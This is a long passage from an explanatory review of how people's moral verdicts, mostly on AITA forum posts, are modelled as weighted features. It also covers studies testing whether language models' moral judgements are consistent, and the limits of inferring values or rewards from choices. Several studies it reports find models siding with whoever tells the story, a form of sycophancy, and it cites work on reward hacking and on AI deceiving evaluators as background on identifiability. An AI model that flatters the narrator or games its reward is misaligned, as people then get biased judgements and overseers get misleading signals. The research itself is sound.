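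The features can also be unreliable. In one example, a father steals for his starving children, and the language model gave this one theft four labels that are unlikely to all be correct: stealing from neighbours, warehouses, a fruit stall and a cafeteria.

Matching the majority doesn't require finding the right context either. With the handwritten features, the program chose the right context for 38% of scenarios on average but the right verdict for 59%. Contexts with 55% and 90% support both lead to a prediction of "support", so the program can confuse them and still get the verdict right. In an earlier trial on a different set of thefts, it found the right context 82% of the time, compared with 40% to 54% for three standard methods. All four methods used the same features, so this is good evidence for the way COMETH fits its weights, but the trial covered only one act.

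The grouping method may matter little for prediction. When Morlat and colleagues replaced theirs with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, agreement with the majority was similar. They prefer their own method because its contexts are finer and more stable. K-means often grouped scenarios that 40% of people condemned with scenarios that 80% condemned.

The results are modest evidence that describable features of a situation help predict verdicts on killing and stealing, but they give little support for using the method on lies. Letters would also be harder to process than these scenarios, which are worded so uniformly that the first step was unnecessary. The algorithm sorted the original texts into the six acts almost perfectly, and did slightly worse on the language model's short phrases.

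Sauter and Schirmer avoided the circularity by choosing the contexts first. They altered each dilemma in one of three ways while keeping the two available actions the same, then asked 132 people to choose. Replacing a stranger with someone close, such as a family member, raised the share who would break a moral rule by 12.2 percentage points. Describing the victims' suffering vividly raised it by 10.5 points, and spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule raised it by 8.3. These increases can't be a product of how the researchers grouped the answers. They could still come from changes in the scores instead of the weights, because a vivid description may make people think the suffering is worse.

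### When context reverses a unanimous preference

If context changes the weights, ignoring it can affect which option comes out best. Szabo and Modgil, who put weights on whole ethical theories, let these weights differ between the options in a single decision. A theory may be a reliable guide to one option but not to another, as when their firefighting robot can foresee the result of rescuing a patient but not of saving insulin.

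Suppose we score two options under theory U, which is based on consequences, and theory D, which is based on duties. The first option scores 10 under U and 2 under D, and the second scores 9 under U and 1 under D, so the first is better under both theories. Each theory starts with a weight of 0.5. The consequences of the first option are hard to predict, so we multiply U's weight for that option by 0.1, which gives 0.05. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives about 0.09 for U and 0.91 for D.

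| | Score from U | Score from D | Weights on U and D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 10 | 2 | 0.09 and 0.91 | 2.7 |
| Second option | 9 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 5.0 |

The second option ranks higher overall, although both theories rank the first option higher. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the overall ranking to put one option above another whenever every theory does. The violation could not occur if both options had the same weights, because the first option scores one point more on each theory and so its total would be one point higher whatever those weights were.

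Szabo and Modgil prove that such reversals are possible whenever one theory scores the worse option higher than another theory scores the better one. Here, U gives the second option 9 and D gives the first option 2. If nearly all the weight for the first option is on D and nearly all the weight for the second is on U, the totals approach 2 and 9. Their proof also covers a more cautious rule, which uses the lower of a theory's weight and its reliability. Under this rule, the first option scores 3.3 in the example and still loses.

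In their own example, the robot uses two versions of utilitarianism. One always calculates consequences, and it scores the insulin 1 and the patient 0. The other follows a rule for saving lives where it has one and calculates consequences otherwise, and it scores them 4 and 3. The robot's computer is too weak to make any of the calculations reliable, but the rule for saving the patient needs no calculation. The weights start at 0.6 and 0.4. They stay the same for the insulin, because both theories are equally unreliable there, but shift to 0.13 and 0.87 for the patient. The totals are 2.2 for the insulin and 2.61 for the patient, so the robot saves the patient even though both theories score the insulin higher.

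Szabo and Modgil interpret these reversals as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of a population reverses in the whole. The best-known case is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. According to the University of Toronto's *Confounding variables and Simpson’s paradox*, the university admitted about 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants, yet there seemed to be no bias against women in individual departments. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

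The example with U and D has the same arithmetic. Suppose an easy department admits all the women who apply and 90% of the men, while a hard department admits 20% of the women and 10% of the men. If 9% of the women and half of the men apply to the easy department, the university admits 27% of women and 50% of men. The departments correspond to the theories, and the shares of applicants correspond to the weights. Szabo and Modgil conclude that the violation shows the limits of combining moral views without regard to context, rather than a defect in their method.

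The comparison with Berkeley arguably rests on two unstated assumptions. Admission rates all have the same unit, but a 9 from U and a 2 from D are comparable only if the two theories share a scale. If D's scores were 20 and 10 instead of 2 and 1, D's preferences would be the same, but the totals would be 19.1 and 9.5, and the first option would win.

The objection also applies to how the method treats unreliability. Shifting weight from U to D lowers the first option's total only because D's scores happen to be smaller. If an option had scored 2 under U and 10 under D, the same doubt about U would have raised its total from 6 to 9.3. Doubt about an option's consequences is surely no reason to rate it higher. It would make more sense to adjust the score. Suppose the first option's score of 10 under U depends on a forecast with a 10% chance of being right, and the score would be 0 if the forecast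 were wrong. The expected score is then 1. The second option now scores higher under U, so the theories no longer agree and there is no paradox.

This reply works less well when the doubt concerns the theory itself. Szabo and Modgil mention a rule against vehicles in a park, written without ambulances in mind. Someone who trusts the rule less in an emergency isn't uncertain about any fact, so a lower weight seems a natural way to represent the change. Szabo and Modgil don't claim that people do or should adjust weights by either of their rules.

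### Simpson's paradox in verdicts

Simpson's paradox can arise in verdicts without any comparison between theories, because the share of judges who assign blame has the same meaning in every case. Suppose the posts on a forum describe equal numbers of honest and dishonest acts, with some posts about surprise parties and some about money.

| | Surprise parties | Money | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
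| Honest acts blamed | 5% | 60% | 54.5% |
| Lies blamed | 30% | 90% | 36% |

In both settings, judges blame lies more than honest acts. But if 90% of the lies are about parties and 90% of the honest acts are about money, honest acts get more blame than lies in the combined data. A researcher who ignored the setting and fitted a single dishonesty weight to all the posts would get a negative one.

The researcher can fix this by including the setting in the model or fitting each setting separately, but can't use COMETH's method to find the settings. The four blame rates in the table are far enough apart that the program would put each kind of case in its own context. No context would then contain both lies and honest acts, so the researcher couldn't estimate a dishonesty weight in any of them.

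## Values in the reasons commenters give, compared with language models

Most AITA commenters give a reason with their verdict. Someone who votes YTA on the lie about the sister's novel, for example, may add that she deserved the truth. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) counts the values in thousands of such reasons and compares them with the values language models cite. The counts show which values people mention when they judge, but they are a poor measure of how much weight people give each value.

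### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

Russo and colleagues downloaded 22,451 AITA posts from July to December 2024, with 684,360 direct replies, and kept the replies labelled YTA or NTA. They wanted to put the same dilemmas to language models, but models may have seen similar posts in training and tend to side with whoever is telling the story. They therefore had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, retell each post without the forum's jargon. They then asked it three times whether each retelling still looked like an AITA post, and kept the 7.2% for which it answered no every time. These 1,618 dilemmas, with 32 verdicts and reasons each (51,776 in total), make up the Moral Dilemma Dataset.

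The retelling removed most of the bias towards the narrator. On the original posts, the models matched commenters well when over 90% of them supported the poster, but much less well when over 90% blamed the poster. On the retellings, the models matched commenters about equally well in both cases. In a check with 100 people, readers of the retellings understood the stories much as readers of the originals did. But the commenters had judged the originals, so they and the models weren't responding to quite the same text.

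The sample is unlikely to be typical of the forum, because it is split almost equally among five bands of agreement, from near-even splits to near unanimity. It is also unclear which verdict is more common in the sample. The published paper gives 63% YTA and 27% NTA, while the preprint, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025), gives the reverse, and the preprint's version fits other AITA data better. In both versions the figures add up to only 90%, although the researchers had dropped the other labels.

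### From reasons to value profiles

The researchers turned the reasons into a list of values in three steps.

1. Extract the values. The Value Kaleidoscope, a language model built to identify values in text, produced 3,783 different expressions, such as "emotional well-being of your brother".
2. Group them. An algorithm sorted expressions with similar meanings into 73 clusters. The clusters overlapped heavily, scoring 0.09 on a measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1.
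3. Name and tidy the groups. GPT-4o-mini labelled the clusters, and five people then merged and corrected them. Four of the five arrived at the same 60 values.

The table shows how often some of these values came up, as a share of all mentions.

| Value | Commenters | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 5.5% | 22.3% |
| Care | 3.9% | 12.7% |
| Well-being | 2.2% | 10.9% |
| Compassion | 4.5% | 6.6% |
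| Honesty | 3.5% | 4.7% |
| Justice | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| Each group's ten most common values | 35.2% | 81.6% |

Nine of the ten most common values were the same for both groups, but the models concentrated on them far more. Russo and colleagues also measured how widely values were spread for each dilemma, on a scale from 0 (every reason names the same value) to 1 (mentions are spread evenly over all the values). Commenters averaged 0.57 and models 0.46. Some difference is to be expected, because answers from 32 people will usually vary more than repeated answers from the same few models. The ten models, which included GPT-4o-mini, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, are several generations old.

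To make the models' answers more varied, the researchers built a profile of values for each topic. They began with each value's share of mentions across all human reasons, then let each topic depart from those shares. A parameter, α, controls how far a topic can depart, and they set it to 10. In the standard version of this method, a topic's share for a value is:

(α × overall share + mentions in the topic) / (α + all mentions in the topic)

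If honesty makes up 3.5% of mentions overall but 30 of the 100 in one topic, an α of 10 gives it a share of (0.35 + 30)/110, or about 28%, in that topic. With thousands of mentions, α would hardly matter. But Russo and colleagues report much worse results with an α of 1 or 50 than with 10, so they probably sampled the profiles in some other way.

For each human verdict on a dilemma, the researchers drew a set of values from the topic's profile, such as the three most prominent, with weights that add up to 1. They gave these to the model as its own priorities and told it to judge only by them. A model might answer the same dilemma once with most weight on honesty and again with most weight on family, so its verdicts could vary as people's do.

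### How well the profiles worked

Russo and colleagues measured the gap between the percentage of people and the percentage of model answers that called the act acceptable. For comparison, the last row of the table shows the calculated gap for a judge who decides every verdict by coin toss.

| Method | All dilemmas | Most divided dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT models | 25 points | 34 points |
| Ten models combined | 22 points | about 30 points |
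| With value profiles | 8 points | 5 points |
| Coin toss | about 25 points | about 5 points |

On this measure, the GPT models did no better than coin flips. They tended to repeat one verdict where people were split. On the most divided dilemmas, the profiles only matched coin flips, so any source of variety might have helped there. But the 8-point gap across all dilemmas shows that the steered answers also followed the majority when there was one. The method also reduced the gap on 300 new dilemmas, from 24 points to 11.

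Profiles built from the six concerns of moral foundations theory brought no improvement. This suggests that the specific values matter, but another possible explanation is that six concerns allow less variety than 60. Profiles with randomly chosen values would have been a better test.

In a separate test, 100 people each compared five pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair combining several profiles and the other an ordinary model answer. They rated the combined answers as reflecting more perspectives (4.46 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale), but preferred them only 51.6% of the time. That split, 258 to 242 over 500 comparisons, could easily be chance, although Russo and colleagues report it as significant.

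### Whether naming a value measures its weight

The steering prompt describes the numbers in a profile as the weight the model places on each value, but they come from counts of mentions. These counts depend heavily on how often each value is at stake. Suppose autonomy is at stake in 60% of posts and has a weight of 1, while honesty is at stake in 10% and has a weight of 3. If commenters name every value at stake, autonomy gets six times as many mentions as honesty, although its weight is only a third as large.

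Mentioning a value also doesn't show which side a commenter takes. Russo and colleagues give the example of a parent who won't pay for a brother's graduate school. Two commenters appeal to family, but one blames the parent because "family comes first", while the other sides with the parent because of the duty to the children.

In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) compared the themes in commenters' and models' reasons with their verdicts. They used 10,826 AITA posts from October 2022 to March 2023, each with its top comment and the answers of seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Haiku. Top comments that mentioned fairness were more likely to favour the poster, and those that mentioned feelings were less likely to. Most of the models showed the same pattern for fairness, but whether a model mentioned honesty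 usually made little difference to its verdict. Honesty could still have weight, because a reason can mention it either to condemn a lie or to defend an unwelcome truth.

People may also decide first and then look for a reason. For example, a commenter who disliked the writer's tone might say that the problem was the lie about the novel. If everyone who blames the writer mentions honesty and everyone else mentions kindness, the counts of the two values add no information beyond the vote.

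Evidence from language models suggests that a reason can leave out what influenced the verdict. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, gave GPT-4.1 and three small open models 250 AITA posts, preceded by short unrelated passages about things such as a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. The passages changed the probabilities of some verdicts by as much as 28 percentage points on average, but the values in the models' reasons didn't differ significantly. Researchers therefore can't assume that a stated reason caused the verdict, though this doesn't prove that human reasons are equally incomplete.

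Considerations that seem obvious may go unmentioned. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) tested this on models with 100 dilemmas for which philosophers had listed what a good analysis should cover. Ordinary answers from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 68% to 72% of the philosophers' points, while the same models' own lists of considerations covered 84% to 89%. So a model can identify a value that it leaves out of an answer, which weakens the case that the models in Russo and colleagues' study couldn't identify the values they rarely named. But a long list doesn't show that a model can weigh what is on it. Even the lists from Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81% of the philosophers' points.

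Reasons are still useful for finding dimensions a researcher might have missed, but the weights on those dimensions have to come from the verdicts.

### How easily models' verdicts change

Several studies have given language models everyday dilemmas and varied how they told the story or asked the question. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B on 2,939 AITA posts from January to March 2025. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite the posts without changing the conflict.

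| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated runs) | 8.3% |
| A sentence or trivial detail | 7.5% |
| A remark meant to influence the judge | 10.8% |
| The narration | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system message | 22.5% |
| No request for a verdict | 55.0% |

Changing a detail in a post made no more difference than asking again about the unchanged post. Retelling the post in the third person, or in the first person without AITA language, had a much larger effect. Some of that effect may come from the instructions, which the researchers adapted to each format.

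When the models received only the story, they gave free-form advice, which a classifier converted into verdicts. The share of verdicts blaming only the poster fell from 38% to 9%. The 55% in the table is uncertain because two people who labelled a sample of the advice agreed only 66% of the time.

Small changes to a post mattered most in close cases. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

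In the basic model, such changes could come from the baseline b alone, which would leave the exchange rates unchanged, or from the weights. The share of changed verdicts isn't enough to tell which.

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, tested newer models on AITA posts whose top comment blamed the poster. They compared each model's verdict on the poster's own account with its verdict on a neutral third-person version. A score of 0.5 means the neutral version draws more blame as often as it draws less, and a higher score means the model favours the narrator. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, so they showed no tendency to favour the narrator. Llama 4 Scout, an older model, scored 0.56. A model that scores near 0.5 may still change its verdicts between versions, because changes in opposite directions cancel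 out.

Instructions about tone could still affect the verdict. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to engage more openly with the user's perspective, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56. When the model answered first and then revised only the tone, its score was 0.48.

### Whether models have consistent weights

Fixed weights would give every act a total, so a model that used them could rank any set of acts from worst to least bad. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5.2 and versions of Llama 4, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok had such rankings. The models compared wrongs in pairs, such as a physical harm and an act of disloyalty, and picked the worse one. Each model judged six sets of wrongs twice, with the order of each pair reversed the second time.

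Choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 tests, but the preferences were consistently strong in only 8. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with no change in three of its six sets.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all its tests, four of the five models produced almost the same ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, as for most people in an earlier study. But this ranking didn't match any that the models had produced in individual tests, so the researchers consider it an artefact of averaging. It may still be partly real, because a bias towards whichever option comes first could disrupt every individual ranking but would largely cancel when both orders are averaged. The study also used the probabilities of the models' first word, before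 any reasoning.

In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models add up moral considerations, as the basic model assumes. Ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared people described by one act and people described by two. The sum of the ratings for single acts explained 73% of the variance in the ratings for pairs of acts.

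Some of the rest was systematic. Someone with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong ranked above someone with two minor virtues, although the sums were nearly equal. The average advantage was 35 rating points, which corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons. All ten models showed this preference, including on five comparisons that had divided 25 human participants.

### How models respond to relationships and severity

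Sauter and Schirmer also tested 22 language models in their experiment, in which people became more willing to break a rule to help someone close to them. Nearly all the models shifted in the same direction as people, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, however, the models responded most to a description of the benefits and least to closeness, the reverse of people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception, responding most strongly to suffering and closeness.

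A model that agreed with people on the original dilemmas didn't necessarily respond to context as they did. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people almost twice as often as the older open model OpenHermes 2.5 did, but OpenHermes came closer to matching how people's choices shifted when the benefits or the suffering became more explicit. The human comparison was small, so these differences are uncertain, but they suggest that checking a model's ordinary verdicts can't show whether its trade-off weights change with context as people's do.

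*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) varies both the severity of a crime, from minor to critical, and how close the witness is to the offender, who is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Six models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered whether reporting the crime is right, whether people would report it, and whether the model itself would. On average, more than 90% of answers were yes for whether reporting is right and for whether the model would do it, but only about half were yes for whether people would.

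The researchers counted words associated with loyalty, fairness, care and authority in the models' reasons. Loyalty's share rose with closeness and fell with severity, and closeness had the larger effect. Both effects were strongest when the models predicted what people would do. This looks like a weight on loyalty that depends on context, but the measure has the same problem as other counts of mentions. The word list also treats "companion" as a loyalty word, so a reason could score higher just by describing the relationship.

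### Language models as annotators

Many studies of moral judgement now use language models to produce the dimension scores. Chen and colleagues used them to rate severity, Over and Greenberg used them to score scenarios, and COMETH used them to label features. If a model is more likely to detect autonomy than loyalty, the weights a researcher fits to human verdicts may partly reflect that bias.

The wording of the scoring prompt can make this more likely. In *BayesBench*, the labeller also rates how much each fact matters to the verdict, from 1 for an incidental detail to 5 for one that could reverse the verdict by itself. This rating combines how strongly a dimension is present with how much it counts. If a researcher used it as a dimension score, the model's weights would be built into the data, and the fitted weights would show only how people's weights differed from the model's.

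A limit on the number of values can have a similar effect. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) prompts a model to list one to three of 16 values for each option, in order of importance. If four values are at stake, the model has to leave one out, and it may choose which based on its own priorities.

Isley and colleagues separated scoring from weighting when they measured how open a reply sounds to another person's view. GPT-5.6 Luna scored features such as hedging and acknowledgement, and the researchers fitted the weights to people's ratings of 2,860 texts. The combined measure correlated with the human ratings at 0.48, compared with 0.34 for an existing software package. However, these features of wording are probably easier to score than dishonesty or harm.

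Researchers need to check the scores against human scores separately for each dimension. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a model rated how good or bad 229 acts were on a five-level scale. Its ratings matched the median of three human raters for 90% of the acts and were more than one level off for only one act, but the model was rating short descriptions of single acts.

In the study of reporting crimes, four people chose which moral concerns were relevant in 80 scenarios. When the models predicted human behaviour, they tended to use a larger share of loyalty words in scenarios where people thought loyalty was relevant (a correlation of about 0.7), but a smaller share of care words where people thought care was relevant (−0.54).

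Using scores from several models wouldn't remove a leaning they all share. In Zhang and colleagues' study, when one model rated a person higher or lower than the sum of the two acts predicted, the others tended to do the same (an average correlation of 0.57). Models can therefore agree closely with each other even when they all score a dimension differently from people.

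## What verdicts cannot determine about the weights

More verdicts make estimates of the weights more precise. But different weights can predict exactly the same verdicts, and then no amount of data of that kind can distinguish between them. A weight is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value.

In the running example, judges have a baseline of −1, a dishonesty weight of 1.5 and a harm weight of 1.0. Even if they keep these values in every context, a researcher who fits the basic model to different groups of posts could get very different results.

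| Group of posts | Fitted dishonesty weight | Fitted harm weight | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No complications | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Verdicts are twice as noisy | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Dishonesty and harm always have equal scores | Anything | 2.5 minus the dishonesty weight | Anything |
| Raters score harm at half its size | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.75 |

### Noise and the size of the weights

Verdicts on work posts may be noisier than others because commenters know little about each other's workplaces, or because the posts differ in more unscored details. If the noise doubles, the model divides z by 2, so the baseline becomes −0.5 and the weights become 0.75 and 0.5. Judges then blame 56% of harmless lies instead of 62%, and 68% of harmful lies instead of 82%. Someone who looked only at the dishonesty weight might conclude that people care half as much about honesty at work as elsewhere.

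*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of a labeller who picks the better of two options 90% of the time, but would pick it only 75% of the time if the noise in their choices doubled. Choices between two options can't show whether the noise has grown or the options have become closer in value. They identify only the difference in value divided by the noise, according to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026).

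Sociologists have the same problem when they compare groups of people. In *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, Allison (1999) warned that the coefficients of a logistic model also depend on how much the outcome varies for reasons the researcher hasn't measured. His example was biochemists' promotion to associate professor. In the figures that Williams (2024) reproduces in a handout of the same name, the coefficient on duration (time in the lower rank) was 1.91 for men and 1.41 for women. An extra year may have improved women's chances less, but the coefficient would also be smaller if a year counted just as much and women's careers varied more in ways that nobody recorded. Testing for a difference between the groups within a single model doesn't help, because this is equivalent to fitting them separately, as Allison shows.

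One solution is to assume that at least one weight is the same in both contexts and use it to compare the noise. Suppose the fitted weights are 1.5 for dishonesty and 1.0 for harm in family posts, and 0.75 and 1.0 in work posts. If people care equally about dishonesty in both contexts, the work verdicts are twice as noisy and the true harm weight is twice as large at work. If people care equally about harm, the noise is the same and the true dishonesty weight is half as large at work. Either way, the exchange rate (the dishonesty weight divided by the harm weight) falls from 1.5 to 0.75, so researchers should compare exchange rates between contexts rather than the sizes of the weights.

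*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) separates the two by making the weights add up to 1 and reporting the noise separately, as a temperature. In the running example, the weights become 0.6 and 0.4 in both contexts, and the temperature is 0.4 for ordinary posts and 0.8 for work posts. This is convenient, but it doesn't show why the temperature is higher for work posts, because judges who care half as much about everything would give the same verdicts as judges who are twice as noisy.

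Numerical ratings can help because greater noise doesn't shrink linear regression coefficients. If judges rated wrongness from 0 to 100, extra noise would scatter their ratings more widely without changing the average effect of a lie. Comparing weights between contexts would still require judges to use the scale the same way in both.

Exchange rates are reliable only if the noise is equal across the cases within a context. If lies confuse judges and double the noise, judges blame 56% of harmless lies. A researcher who compared these with cases that involve neither lies nor harm would estimate the dishonesty weight as 1.25 instead of its true value, 1.5. Cases with both a lie and harm would reveal the mistake, because the fitted weights predict blame in 78% of them and judges assign it in only 68%. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) argues more generally that choices can look random even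 when the options aren't close in value, because the options are hard to compare or because people have different preferences.

Some judges are also noisier than others. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses models that estimate each judge's reliability, so that careless judges have less influence. If the difference arises only because work posts attract more careless commenters, asking the same people to judge both kinds of post would remove it.

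### Scores that rise and fall together

If each lie in a column has the same score, x, for dishonesty and for harm, the total is −1 + 1.5x + 1.0x, or −1 + 2.5x. Any two weights that add up to 2.5 then fit the verdicts equally well, so judges who care only about honesty would give the same verdicts as judges who care only about harm.

Cases where the scores differ solve the problem. Weights of 2.0 and 0.5 predict the same 82% blame for a harmful lie as the original weights do. But they predict 73% instead of 62% for a harmless lie, and 38% instead of 50% for an honest act that does harm. *The Missing Coefficients* states that comparisons determine the weights only if the differences between the options cover every dimension independently. A model with 15 dimensions needs at least 15 comparisons, none of which is a combination of the others.

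Real scores are rarely perfectly correlated, but a strong correlation still makes the weights hard to estimate. If the dishonesty and harm scores have a correlation of 0.9, a researcher needs roughly five times as many posts to estimate each weight as precisely as with uncorrelated scores. If the estimated dishonesty weight is too high, the harm weight is usually too low, so the exchange rate between them is especially uncertain. The overlap between saving time and saving fuel caused the same problem in the driving simulation.

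Lying and harm may overlap more in one context than another. If lies to colleagues vary in how much harm they do, but lies to a spouse almost always hurt, researchers can estimate the weights for work much more precisely than those for marriage. A difference between the two sets of weights could then easily be due to chance.

### Scores on different scales

People who write about their families may describe harm only briefly because most readers know what it is like to fall out with a sister. If raters score only what is on the page, they may give this harm half the score they would give equal harm in a work post. The judges still understand how bad it was and blame the writer as much as if it had been described in full. One true unit of harm then appears in the data as 0.5, so the fitted harm weight has to be 2.0 instead of 1.0 to explain the verdicts. This lowers the exchange rate between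 honesty and harm from 1.5 to 0.75, which makes it look as if people put honesty above harm at work and harm above honesty at home. Comparing exchange rates doesn't protect against this error.

Adding the same amount to every score does less damage. If raters scored harm 0.5 too high in all family posts, harm's weight would still be 1.0, and only the baseline would change, from −1 to −1.5.

Researchers can check the scales by asking raters to score a few reference cases, called anchors, in each context. If raters give equivalent harms a 1 in a work post and a 0.5 in a family post, the researchers can double the harm scores for family posts. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) makes a related correction to mental health experts' numerical ratings by estimating an offset and a slope for each expert, which describe how far that person's ratings are shifted and stretched. A study of letters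 would need to estimate an offset and a slope for each context.

To choose the anchors, someone has to decide that two harms in different contexts are equal. This is fairly easy for money or lost working days, but much harder for a betrayal, which may hurt more when it comes from a sister.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning has further ambiguities. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the reward functions for which a given pattern of behaviour is optimal, and there can be a great many. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that they always include a reward of zero everywhere, because every behaviour is then equally good. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. The preference model rules out zero weights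 more directly, since with a baseline of zero they would give every person a 50% chance of being blamed. But it can do so only because it assumes that judges follow a logistic rule.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what different kinds of data can determine about a reward function. They assumed unlimited data and people who choose exactly as the model predicts. If people judge the kind lie worse than the cruel truth 62% of the time, the logistic rule implies that the lie is worse by about 0.5. Enough comparisons give us the difference in total reward, or return, between any two courses of action. They don't give us the returns themselves, because adding the same amount to every return changes no comparison. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, note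 that the differences are enough to find the best policy if people can see everything that happens.

The returns don't always determine the reward for each step. If every lie in a set of stories eventually comes out, one judge might count 1.5 against the writer for telling the lie, while another might count 0.5 for telling it and 1.0 when the sister learns the truth. Without discounting, both totals are 1.5, so comparing whole stories can't show that the judges object to different things. Stories in which the lie never comes out would distinguish them, because the totals would be 1.5 and 0.5.

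A similar ambiguity arises when outcomes depend on chance and we observe only what people do. If half of all lies are discovered, a penalty of 2 for those lies and 0 for the rest has the same average as a penalty of 1 for every lie, so people with either set of penalties would behave the same way. But if 90% of lies were discovered, the average penalties would be 1.8 and 1, and their behaviour could differ. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the reward depends on what happens next, a reward function learned from behaviour in one environment may be almost unrelated to the true one in another. In this example, asking people directly whether a lie is worse when it is discovered would show which set of penalties they have.

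Sometimes the judges don't have the information either. Lang and colleagues show that when people see only part of what happened, some ambiguity can remain even if the researcher knows exactly what those people believe about the rest. If letters never mention whether the sister suspected a lie, the verdicts reveal only an average of how judges would view the two possibilities.

Perfectly consistent answers can reveal less than noisy ones, as with the simulated drivers who always took the best route. If a columnist always considers the lie worse than the cruel truth, and the cruel truth has a weight of 1.0, the lie's weight could be 1.1, 1.5 or 15. Noisy answers show how far apart the two weights are, but only if the researcher has the right model of the noise. If half the judges behind the 62% figure had tossed a coin, the other half must have picked the lie about 74% of the time, which implies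 a difference in weights of about 1.1 instead of 0.5. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that when judges have different values, comparisons of two options can't identify the types of judge, and researchers need rankings of three or more.

In some cases, comparisons don't even determine the best course of action. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example, adapted here to a difficult conversation with a friend. The conversation is equally likely to mend the friendship or end it. Ending it is worth −10, and staying silent is worth 0. Judges who compare outcomes without noise will prefer mending the friendship to silence, and silence to ending it, whether mending it is worth 9 or 11. But having the conversation is better on average than staying silent only if mending the friendship is worth more than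 10.

Noise doesn't always solve the problem. In another of their examples, an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal, so it should get there as quickly as possible. If it gained 1 point per step instead, it should avoid the goal. When people compare equally long extracts of the agent's behaviour by adding up the points, both reward functions predict the same answers, with or without noise. A similar question for an advice columnist would be whether another month in an unhappy marriage is better or worse than leaving.

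Knox and colleagues propose that people compare extracts of behaviour by regret, meaning how far each falls short of the best available. They prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind always determine the best policy. In a delivery game, regret also predicted real people's preferences better than total points did.

The regret model assumes that people know what the best behaviour would be. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) argues that the model can give wrong results when people hold false beliefs. In the paper's example, someone wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right but mistakenly believes that it can get there faster by leaving the grid on the left. The regret model would infer that the person values being on the left. The paper's alternative adds the points in an extract to an estimate of how well the person expects things to go afterwards.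 Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separates the person's goals from their beliefs, given two assumptions about how people's preferences fit together. A columnist who recommends a frank talk may value frankness or may expect the talk to go well. To tell which, a researcher would need comparisons in which the talk goes badly.

### Values and mistakes

The methods so far assume that the researcher knows roughly how people turn their values into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", the process that turns the reward function into behaviour, including every bias and mistake. Without some restriction on the planner, any reward function fits any behaviour, because a planner could produce that behaviour whatever the rewards are.

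Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour may not be the right one, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. In one absurd explanation, the person values nothing and follows a fixed routine. In another, the person's only goal is to do exactly what they do. In a third, which is about as simple as the true explanation, the person wants the opposite of everything they really want and always picks the worst option. For example, judges with a baseline of 1 and weights of −1.5 and −1.0, who lean towards whichever verdict they think is wrong, would give the same verdicts as the judges in the running example.

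Simplicity therefore gives no reason to prefer the true explanation to its reverse. It would also favour the fixed routine over the true explanation, because an accurate account of human biases needs much more detail than a description of the behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture, and the whole argument assumes that simplicity is measured in a reasonable programming language. Neither point affects their conclusion that behaviour alone can't separate values from mistakes.

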